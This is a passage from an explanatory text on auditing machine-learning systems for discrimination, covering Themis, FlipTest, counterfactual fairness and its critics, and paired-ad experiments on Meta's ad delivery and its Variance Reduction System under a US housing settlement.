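The score can detect unequal treatment that a comparison of group totals misses. Galhotra and colleagues describe a lender that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but the lender selects applicants differently in each group.

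The tests covered 20 versions of eight systems that predict income or credit quality. Twelve of the versions came from earlier research on avoiding discrimination. One of these was a decision tree trained to treat men and women equally. Its share of positive decisions differed by only 0.52 percentage points between the sexes, but changing sex altered the decision for 11.27% of inputs. Changing race altered it for 38.4%, so the attempt to remove one kind of discrimination may have made another worse.

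These percentages are less precise than they look. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the difference in group totals cannot exceed the causal score when both cover all possible inputs, but several of their published results violate this limit. One model has a difference of 8.9 points between the sexes and a causal score of 7.2%, presumably because both figures are estimates from random samples. Adding characteristics to the test can also raise the score but cannot lower it. The decision tree's score reached 77.2% when the program could change sex, race or marital status, partly because each added characteristic gives the decision another chance to change.

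A bigger problem is that the random inputs include people who are unlikely to exist. The census data in these tests record both sex and family relationship, so changing only sex can produce a woman listed as a husband. A model has seen few such records in training, if any, so its predictions for them may be close to arbitrary. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this problem with correlated inputs, and they also define an "apparent" score that covers only a chosen set of inputs, such as records typical of a bank's customers.

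However, they warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. A rule that refuses southern users with new phones harms nobody while no such users exist, but it will harm people in the south once they upgrade. Testing unusual records is sensible before a company launches a model, but the apparent score is more relevant to an audit of the errors that current users face.

Recent research still searches for individual cases. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the usual aim as finding as many "individual discriminatory instances" as possible, in datasets that allow between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion different records. The resulting count depends on how extensively the program searches, so it does not estimate how many users the model treats unfairly. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) similarly notes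 that these tests typically show that discriminatory cases exist but do not measure whether a gap between groups is statistically significant. *TabChange* (2026) addresses the narrower task of making precise changes to attributes in tabular data.

### FlipTest and realistic counterparts

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids inputs that describe impossible people by comparing each member of one group with a realistic counterpart in the other. To compare women with men, for example, it pairs them so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible, a method called optimal transport. In practice, a neural network approximates this pairing and generates a male counterpart for each woman.

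If $G(x)$ is the counterpart of person $x$, the flipset is everyone whose decision differs from their counterpart's:

$$F=\{x:\ h(x)\ne h(G(x))\}.$$

The auditor divides it into $F^+$, the people whom the model flags although it does not flag their counterparts, and $F^-$, the reverse. With two groups of $n$ people and an exact pairing, every member of the second group is somebody's counterpart, so

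$$\frac{|F^+|-|F^-|}{n}=\text{share flagged in the first group}-\text{share flagged in the second}.$$

If the auditor includes only responders, this difference has the same size as the gap in false negative rates. The auditor therefore learns nothing more from the net number of flips than from an ordinary comparison with group labels. FlipTest adds a description of the people whose decisions flip.

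One test used an artificial hiring dataset with two features, work experience and hair length. The model hired men and women at similar rates, 27% and 30%. But among 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. These 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model had used long hair as a proxy for being a woman, which helped to equalise the hiring rates but disadvantaged women with short hair.

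The net 500 flips imply a 5-point difference in hiring rates, but the actual difference was about 3 points, so the generated men were not quite like the real ones. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson checked for this by comparing the distribution of each feature, and the relationships between features, in the real and generated data. Auditors who run bundle tests can use the same checks. Even when the two groups were identical, the method produced 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, so a small flipset may be noise.

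The researchers also built a deliberately biased model from Chicago police data by giving extra weight to drug arrests. It rated 3,683 Black people high-risk, and 1,290 of them had White counterparts whom it rated low-risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people it rated low-risk had White counterparts whom it rated high-risk. Another comparison covered only people whom the city's own risk score had placed below the cut-off. The biased model flagged 5,002 Black people in this group, and 499 of them had White counterparts whom it did not flag. No Black person it left unflagged had a flagged counterpart. This comparison is the closest to a false positive rate, but it judges errors by the city's score instead of by what people later did.

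FlipTest requires a group label for each person. An auditor without labels could match users in one district with users in another, but the test would then compare districts rather than protected groups.

### Counterfactual fairness

FlipTest matches people statistically and makes no assumption about what causes the differences between groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead start from a causal model, a set of equations that describe how a protected attribute $S$ and unobserved background factors $U$ produce a person's other data $X$. A prediction $\hat Y$ is counterfactually fair if

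$$P(\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s}(U)=y\mid X=x,S=s)=P(\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s'}(U)=y\mid X=x,S=s)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other group $s'$. The left side describes the prediction for the actual person. The right side describes the prediction for the same person in a world where their group was different, and it takes three steps to calculate. The auditor infers the background factors from the person's data, changes the group, and then uses the equations to work out the new data and the new prediction.

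"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer's model uses only the car's colour, the insurer will overcharge members of that group.

In an invented numerical version of this example, counterfactual fairness and a single-input test give opposite results. Let $S$ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, let $U$ be aggressiveness, and let liking for red cars be $X=U+S$. Accidents depend only on $U$. A model with both inputs can calculate $X-S$, which equals $U$, and charge everyone correctly. It is counterfactually fair because changing a person's group changes $X$ and $S$ by the same amount. But it fails a single-input test of race, which changes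 $S$ and leaves $X$ alone. A model that uses only $X$ passes that test, although it is counterfactually unfair.

Kusner and colleagues also applied the definition to 21,790 American law students. They assumed that students' race, sex and knowledge, which was not observed, all affected their test scores and grades. Predicting first-year grades from knowledge alone satisfied the definition, but the typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson later compared the two approaches on the same data. With the causal model, they found 811 students whose predictions would improve if their race were different, and with FlipTest they found 835.

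That agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and does not show that the causal model was right. Kusner and colleagues describe such assumptions as "in general unfalsifiable", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments. Later methods relax some requirements. *FairPFN* (2025) describes a framework that sorts variables into a few broad types, so the auditor does not have to specify every causal link. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) compares people similar to the person with people similar to the person's counterfactual version, which gives a measure of uncertainty.

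Other researchers divide a disparity into parts. In an example about reoffending scores, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) separates the direct effect of race on the score from its indirect effect through a person's criminal record. A third part reflects other factors related to race, such as birthplace. Dividing a gap this way could help explain it, but still requires data on race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that measures of counterfactual fairness cannot be applied directly when demographic data are incomplete.

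| Method | What changes | Needs people's group labels | Needs a causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-input or bundle test | Inputs such as district or phone | No | No |
| Themis | Any input, usually in artificial records | No | No |
| FlipTest | The person, for a counterpart in another group | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | The attribute and everything it affects | Yes | Yes |

Without group labels, an auditor cannot use FlipTest or counterfactual fairness to compare protected groups. Themis can still test for discrimination by district, hour or device. It can test for discrimination by race only if race is an input, and a model without that input gets a score of zero however unequal its errors are.

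### AdFisher's simulated users

Researchers can also change an input on a platform whose models they cannot run. In May 2014, Datta, Tschantz and Datta used a program called AdFisher to control 1,000 simulated users, each with its own web browser (*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, 2014). The program set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for half of them and male for the other half. All the simulated users then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected the ads Google showed on the Times of India website.

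The simulated users ran in batches of ten, and the analysis compared them only within a batch, because the ads changed over time. AdFisher trained a classifier on the ads that 900 of the users saw, then used it to guess the gender setting of the other 100, and it was right for 93% of them. The program then shuffled the gender labels within each batch a million times to find out how often chance alone would do this well. The p-value was below 0.00005, even after a correction for the number of experiments.

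The clearest difference was in ads from a career coaching service that promised executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The finding depended almost entirely on this one advertiser. The researchers found no significant difference in four other gender experiments, including a repeat in July, when the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, all to users set to male.

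Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertisers caused the difference, a problem that later researchers reduced by buying the ads themselves. The experiment also changed only the gender setting, whereas real women and men browse differently, so the ads they saw in 2014 may have differed by more or less than these figures suggest. The result is strong evidence that the setting affected the ads on one website in one month, but it does not show how Google's systems work today.

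### Can anyone change a person's race and nothing else?

Some scholars object that the counterfactual question does not make sense for race or sex. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) focus on modularity, the assumption in causal models that one could, at least in principle, change one causal link and leave the others as they were. They argue that this assumption fails for sex and race because many of the supposed effects of these categories are part of what the categories are.

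They compare this with being Catholic. A causal diagram might show Catholicism as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. An individual Catholic may do neither, but if all Catholics gave up Mass and attended synagogue on Saturdays, Catholicism itself would have changed, and there would be no reason to expect it to have the same effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the social meaning of sex includes the association of mathematics with men, so an analyst cannot treat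 sex and the choice of department as separate. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* likewise argues that the practical difficulty of changing somebody's race is not the problem.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that questions about what would have happened if someone's race were different are vague. They imagine an algorithm that rejects a mortgage application from Nora, a Latina woman. Whether she would have got the loan if she were not Latina depends on what else about her would change. She might have the same income and address, or those she would have had with a different family history. They want designers to state which version they mean, what they take race to be, and why.

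Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness lets the effects of the protected attribute change along with the attribute itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe it, not quite accurately, as keeping everything else about the person the same. The objection still applies, because somebody has to decide what those effects are.

Kusner and colleagues had already answered part of the objection by arguing that "changing race" can be shorthand for many specific changes, some of which researchers can make. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application, which alters how an employer perceives the applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart disagree, because there is no agreed account of what the perception of race is.

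Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends such experiments on different grounds. They change a signal of race rather than race itself, so they are compatible with the view that race is a social construction. This is a good answer for hiring, where an employer who rejects a CV because of the name has reacted to something an experimenter can change. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves sociological and moral questions. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that the critics would still object because, if certain names are part of the social meaning of race, changing a name is not separate from race in the way modularity requires.

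Another reply is to drop the assumption of modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) does this with backtracking counterfactuals, which describe the earlier circumstances that would have led to a different present, instead of changing one variable directly. This method still requires data on race and a theory of how those circumstances affect people.

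*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* may offer the most convincing position, which is that researchers can test for discrimination, but every such test depends on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment would be. An auditor who changes a customer's district and calls the result a test for racial discrimination has assumed both without defending them.

Tests that change a person's district or phone avoid the objection as long as the auditor reports the results as findings about districts and phones. People move house and buy new phones, so it makes sense to ask how a model would treat them afterwards.

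## Field experiments on ad delivery

An auditor who cannot run an advertising platform's model can still buy ads on the platform and see who receives them. The recipients are real people with ordinary browsing histories, unlike AdFisher's simulated users. The auditor also chooses the target audience, so an advertiser's targeting cannot explain the result. These experiments give strong evidence that platforms show job and housing ads to men and women, or to Black and White people, at different rates. But they measure who sees an ad, which is only loosely related to how often the model is wrong.

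### How the auction shapes an audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Meta decides which members of that audience see the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score in Meta's auction:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}.$$

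The estimated action rate is a behavioural model's prediction, such as the chance that a user will click on the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid for each user, within the advertiser's budget. Both numbers therefore depend on Meta's systems, and the advertiser sees neither. If the model predicts that men are more likely than women to click on an ad for mechanics, the ad will win more auctions for men, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

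A mostly male audience does not prove that the model scored the ad differently for men and women. Other advertisers may bid more to reach women, in which case the ad would lose more of its auctions for women even if its scores were equal. More men than women may also have been online that day.

### Running two ads at once

In a paired-ad test, the auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, and compares their recipients with each other instead of with the population. Prices and the mix of people online affect both ads alike, so they should not produce a difference between the two groups of recipients. The ads should be ones that a biased system would probably treat differently, such as one for a job mostly held by men and one for a job mostly held by women.

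Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, set out the usual test. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are a group's shares of the people who saw each ad, the skew is $D = s_2 - s_1$ and the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{D}{\sqrt{\hat s(1-\hat s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of recipients and $\hat s$ is the group's share of both sets of recipients combined. If the auditor predicted the direction of the skew in advance, a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

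In an invented example, an auditor targets 15,000 men and 15,000 women with an ad for mechanics and an ad for hairdressers. Each ad reaches 1,000 people. Women make up 38% of those who see the mechanics ad and 44% of those who see the hairdressing ad. Both ads reach fewer women than men, perhaps because it cost more to reach women that day. That would affect both ads, so the 6-point difference between them needs another explanation. Chance is unlikely, since $Z$ is 2.7. With the same percentages but only 200 recipients per ad, $Z$ would be 1.2 and the auditor could not rule out chance.

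Comparing two ads shows how their audiences differ, but not which audience is skewed. It also misses any skew the ads share. If a platform showed every job ad to women less often than it should, two job ads could have identical audiences and the test would detect no skew.

Auditors also need to know recipients' race, which Meta does not report. Meta does report their location, so an auditor can take names from a public voter file that records race and upload an audience of, for example, only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others. Meta's count of recipients by region then gives the auditor a count by race. As with the tests of proxies on voter files, this works only in the few American states that record voters' race.

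### Job, housing and education ads

Researchers had suspected since at least 2013 that platforms' algorithms skewed the audiences of ads, but their studies could not separate the effect of the algorithms from the effects of prices and targeting. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues separated them in 2019 in *Discrimination through Optimization*, the first study to use paired ads. They ran ads for different jobs that targeted the same Facebook users. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black.

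The researchers also made some of the ads' images almost transparent, so that people could not see them but a computer could still analyse them. The audiences remained skewed. Users' reactions to the images cannot explain this, so Facebook's analysis of the images must have affected who saw the ads.

A job ad may reach more men than women because more men are qualified for the job. To account for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann in 2021 paired ads for jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers included many more women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to relatively more men. They did not find a comparable skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without one.

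In 2024 the same researchers paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public universities. For-profit colleges in the United States have enrolled a disproportionate number of Black students, and some have a record of misleading recruitment. Meta showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users. Here the harm comes from seeing the ad rather than missing it, as with the predatory loans in the first section.

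### When the auditor has to infer race

Where voter files omit race, an auditor would have to build the audience with BISG. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann studied how this affects a paired test. Most of the corrections for inferred race described earlier need a probability for each person in the results, but a platform reports only totals. The auditor has a label for everyone in the target audience but can't tell which of them saw the ad.

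In their model, a neutral ad reaches everyone in the audience at the same rate, $R$. A skewed ad reaches the disadvantaged group A at the rate $RS$ and the advantaged group B at the rate $R(2-S)$, so there is no skew when $S=1$. They assume that the first ad is skewed and the second is neutral.

Suppose the audience has $L$ people labelled A and $L$ labelled B. Of those labelled A, a share $q_A$ actually belong to B, and of those labelled B, a share $q_B$ actually belong to A. Leaving out people who belong to neither group, the expected numbers of labelled recipients are

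$$n_A = LR\,[(1-q_A)S+q_A(2-S)],\qquad n_B = LR\,[q_B S+(1-q_B)(2-S)].$$

If the ad is neutral, both expressions equal $LR$ and labelling errors do not change the expected skew. If the ad is skewed, each labelled group mixes people whom the platform favours with people it does not, so the labelled groups look more alike than the real ones. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann prove that, under their assumptions, the measured skew is always smaller than with true labels. They had expected that errors might also exaggerate it.

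The labelling errors can be large. When the researchers applied BISG with a 50% cut-off to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, about 47% of the people it labelled Black were White, and about 14% of those it labelled White were Black. The following invented example uses these rates, with 15,000 people under each label, a delivery rate of 6.5% and a first ad with $S=0.9$.

| Invented example | Black share, first ad | Black share, second ad | Skew | $Z$ |
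|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience built with true race | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 points | 3.1 |
| Audience built with BISG, uncorrected | 48.1% | 50.0% | 1.9 points | 1.2 |
| Audience built with BISG, corrected | 29.2% | 33.5% | 4.3 points | 2.9 |

The skew in ad delivery is clearly significant when measured with true race, but it shrinks by more than half when measured with BISG labels. An auditor using those labels would probably conclude that the platform had treated the ads alike.

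The correction in the last row carries the error rates from the target audience through to the recipients:

1. Estimate $q_A$ and $q_B$ on people whose true group is known and who resemble the target audience.
2. Solve the two equations above for $R$ and $S$, using the numbers of labelled recipients that the platform reports.
3. Calculate how many recipients with each label belong to the other group. For the first ad, $15{,}000\times0.47\times0.065\times1.1\approx504$ of the 969 recipients labelled Black are actually White. That is 52%, compared with 47% in the target audience, because the platform favours White users.
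4. Move these people to their correct group and recalculate the skew and $Z$.

The corrected Black shares are well below half because so many of the people labelled Black are White. These low shares do not matter in a paired test, which uses only the difference between the ads.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested the correction with simulated ads, because nobody knows the true skew of a real platform. They varied the amount of skew, the audience size and the BISG cut-off. When the skew or the audience was small, the uncorrected test missed skew that the corrected test detected. A higher cut-off, which reduces labelling errors, narrowed the range of skews that the uncorrected test missed.

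The correction is a good way to estimate the size of a skew, but its $Z$ is less reliable as evidence that skew exists. The corrected test uses the same recipients as the uncorrected one, and the correction magnifies chance differences along with real ones. The test formula doesn't account for this because it is applied to the corrected numbers as if the auditor had counted them directly. In the invented example, if neither ad were skewed, the corrected test would wrongly report skew about one time in five instead of one in twenty. The simulations used only expected error rates, and random variation in them was left to later work. An auditor who wants to show that skew exists would do better to reach more people than to rely on the corrected $Z$.

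The proof also assumes that the platform's skew depends on users' true race. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann argue that this is reasonable because Meta's models use detailed behavioural data, which probably follow true race more closely than BISG does. But BISG tends to mislabel White people who live in mostly Black areas, and a model that uses location may treat them much like their neighbours. Labelling errors would then hide less of the skew and could exaggerate it, as they did in the insurance study.

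### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta uses BISG to show that it complies with an American legal settlement over its ads. The dispute began with a federal complaint in 2018. In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice sued, alleging that Meta's system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected attributes. The department described the suit as its first over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. In the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a system that would bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser had chosen. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

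The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta launched for housing ads in January 2023. It compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that users in the target audience received from any advertiser in the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The settlement's measure, which is not variance in the usual statistical sense, is

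$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g\bigl|\text{eligible ratio}_g-\text{delivery ratio}_g\bigr|.$$

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but the ad's impressions are 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Using eligible users' recent impressions as the baseline accounts for some people seeing far more ads than others.

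While an ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers the bid for each user to reduce it. The component that sets these adjustments does not receive the user's sex or race. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user's data, and it has learned from past ads which adjustments tend to help. To measure variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG at a 50% cut-off, adding random noise to the race totals to protect privacy.

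The settlement also sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is below a threshold. Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks the figures. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Justice Department accepted the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when Meta met every target.

| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Verified | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Verified |
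|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures match Meta's exactly, but the match is limited confirmation because, for real ads, Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and had little ability to check the totals.

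Guidehouse tested Meta's process more thoroughly on artificial data and found that raising the BISG cut-off from 50% to 60% changed coverage for race by up to about 2 percentage points. Coverage rose at the 10% threshold and fell at the 5% threshold. The privacy noise had little effect on average coverage, but it could greatly change the result for a single ad. When Meta processed the same artificial data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%, so the ad could fall on either side of both thresholds.

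Changing the cut-off compares one set of inferred labels with another, so it does not show how far either is from people's actual race. Inference error may also lead VRS to understate variance, just as it leads an auditor to understate skew. Suppose the first ad in the invented BISG example had an $S$ of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Its variance by estimated race would be 3.7%, within the 5% threshold, but its variance by actual race would be 8.4%. BISG may well make fewer errors on Meta's national data than on the North Carolina sample. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann leave the effect on VRS to future work, because VRS does not compare pairs of ads.

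### Gaps in the settlement terms

Imana, Shen and colleagues identify three ways in which Meta could meet the settlement's targets without improving access to housing ads. One is possible because the targets are based on impressions instead of people. If a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives 100 impressions and the variance by sex can be zero.

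Coverage also gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight, so Meta could leave the largest ads uncorrected. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The race target for larger ads allows a platform to exempt 19% of them. If it exempted the largest 19% of the political ads, the exemption would cover 79% of all impressions. This calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, and there is no evidence that Meta has chosen ads this way. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for the wider set, but this is weak evidence about ads with millions of impressions.

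The third gap is levelling down, in which a platform reduces a disparity by giving the better-served group fewer impressions without giving the other group more. The settlement allows this because it does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn based on this evaluation, adds that VRS covers only sex and race. It does not address disability, national origin, or disparities that affect only a subgroup such as Black women. Covering more attributes would be difficult for the reasons given in earlier sections. For example, BISG does not estimate disability.

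### Testing VRS from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues also adapted paired ads to measure what VRS does in practice. Meta applies VRS to ads that the advertiser declares as housing ads, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once with the declaration and once without. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta might have rejected an undeclared housing ad.

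Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, half to study race and half to study sex. The two ads in a pair went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Separating the audiences weakens the usual control for competition from other advertisers, but the researchers repeated each test on three random audiences.

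VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads with VRS. Those ads were bound to be close to the estimate on average, so VRS may look somewhat better than it would against an independent baseline. But ads as different as golf and hair products would not normally reach such a similar mix of Black and White users, so the reduction is probably real.

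VRS brought this improvement, but ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because with a fixed budget, reaching fewer people raises the cost per person. Six of the pairs used the hair product ad, which Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black users and women. In four of them, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups, so men and White users did not gain the views that women and Black users lost.

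The experiment is good evidence that levelling down can happen, though it comes from one ad, for a product rather than a home. It measures the effect of declaring an ad as housing, which equals the effect of VRS only if the declaration changes nothing else. Guidehouse could not have found the higher cost because it received no data on costs.

Levelling down seems avoidable. Imana, Shen and colleagues tried an alternative to VRS that splits an ad's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost to the advertiser.

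### Employment and credit ads, and Meta's position

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta welcomed Guidehouse's verification as a step towards fairness in its ads and announced that it would extend VRS to employment and credit ads. Meta (2023) also wrote that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad, even when advertisers cannot select users by gender, age or postcode. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 evaluation.

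The voluntary extension seems much weaker than the version the settlement required. When Imana, Shen and colleagues declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. When they declared it as an employment or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without VRS. The comparison covers one ad and three audiences, but the gap is large and appeared each time. Meta has no legal targets for these two categories and has not published any of its own. Employers may therefore be mistaken if they assume that VRS will balance the audience of a job ad.

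### After court oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* stated that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and there has been no public sign of an extension, an early end or a replacement agreement. If the settlement expired on schedule, Meta no longer has to meet its targets or pay anyone to check that it does.

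Public reporting appears to have stopped much earlier. The settlement called for a compliance report every four months, but the U.S. Department of Justice's case page lists only five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The prosecutors' page for compliance news, the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), was still dated January 2025 a year later. Guidehouse may have continued its work without publishing it, but no public figures seem to exist for the period after August 2024.

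It is also unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' online policies, recorded no sentences added to or removed from Meta's help page on housing, employment and financial ads between 28 June and 1 August, and reported that the page was still online on 5 September. The special categories that used to trigger VRS therefore seem to have remained in place after the deadline, but the recorded changes do not mention VRS.

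An outside auditor could repeat the 2025 experiment without Meta's permission to check whether the Variance Reduction System (VRS) still affects who sees housing ads. The experiment's 36 main pairs of ads had a combined budget of $1,440. If an ad declared as housing now reached the same audience as an undeclared one, Meta would probably have turned VRS off or weakened it.

The settlement permanently released Meta from any Fair Housing Act claims that the government already had over these allegations in June 2022. The government also promised not to start a new case over them while the settlement was in force. If that promise has lapsed, the government could sue over more recent housing ads, but this seems unlikely soon because it has retreated from disparate-impact cases.

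### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European equality bodies have ruled against Meta's delivery of job ads. The cases began with experiments by Global Witness, a British campaign group. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures. After about a week, Facebook had shown jobs such as electrician and mechanic mostly to men, and jobs such as teacher and hairdresser mostly to women. Global Witness got similar results in the Netherlands and France.

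Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex and failed in its duty of care towards Dutch users, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with the organisation's lawyer, Berty Bannor. The complaint also alleged age discrimination, because Facebook had shown some ads more to certain age groups, but the Institute did not find any. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

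Bannor said that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses data such as age, gender, interests and location to decide who sees an ad. This acknowledgement is useful evidence because an experiment can show that an audience is skewed but not which inputs caused it. Bannor suspects that race and religion also affect who sees an ad, but the experiments could measure only sex and age.

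At the end of 2025, the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also decided that Meta's algorithm discriminated unlawfully, and gave the company three months to fix the problem. The rulings put pressure on Meta, but unlike a court, neither body can force a company to change its system. Both rulings required proof only that the model's effects were discriminatory, not that its predictions were wrong.

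### Skewed audiences and unequal errors

A skewed audience shows that a platform distributes an ad unequally, but not that its prediction model makes more errors about one group. Suppose an ad for mechanics reaches 600 men and 400 women, and everyone who sees it clicks. The table shows three possibilities for the people who don't see it. A false negative here is someone who would have clicked but did not see the ad.

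| Invented example | Men who would click | Women who would click | False negative rate, men | False negative rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 600 | 400 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal interest | 600 | 600 | 0% | 33% |
| Much greater interest among men | 1,200 | 500 | 50% | 20% |

The auditor gets the same report in each of three cases. If the predictions are perfect, the skew reflects a difference in interest, and the ad misses nobody who would click. If men and women are equally interested, the ad misses a third of the women who would click. If men are much more interested, the ad misses a larger share of men, even though they are most of the audience. A second ad helps rule out prices and the mix of people online as causes, but does not show who would have clicked on either ad.

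The Domino's and Instacart ads make it hard to attribute the skew to qualifications, though men may still have been more interested in the Domino's job. The transparent pictures show that the system adjusted delivery to an ad's content before users could react to it. A prediction based on a stereotype can be accurate on average and still be wrong for women who want to be mechanics.

The errors may also come from outside the prediction model. Bids and quality scores affect the auction, and an ad can lose because a rival has more money. VRS works by changing the bid, so a more balanced audience is not evidence that the estimated action rates have improved. VRS reduces demographic disparity, as defined in the first section. That measure ignores what people would have done, so VRS could widen or narrow the gap in false negative rates.

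To measure that gap, Meta would have to show the ad to a random sample of users, regardless of their predicted interest, and find out which groups the users who clicked belong to. An outside auditor can buy more ads, but the auction will still determine who sees them.
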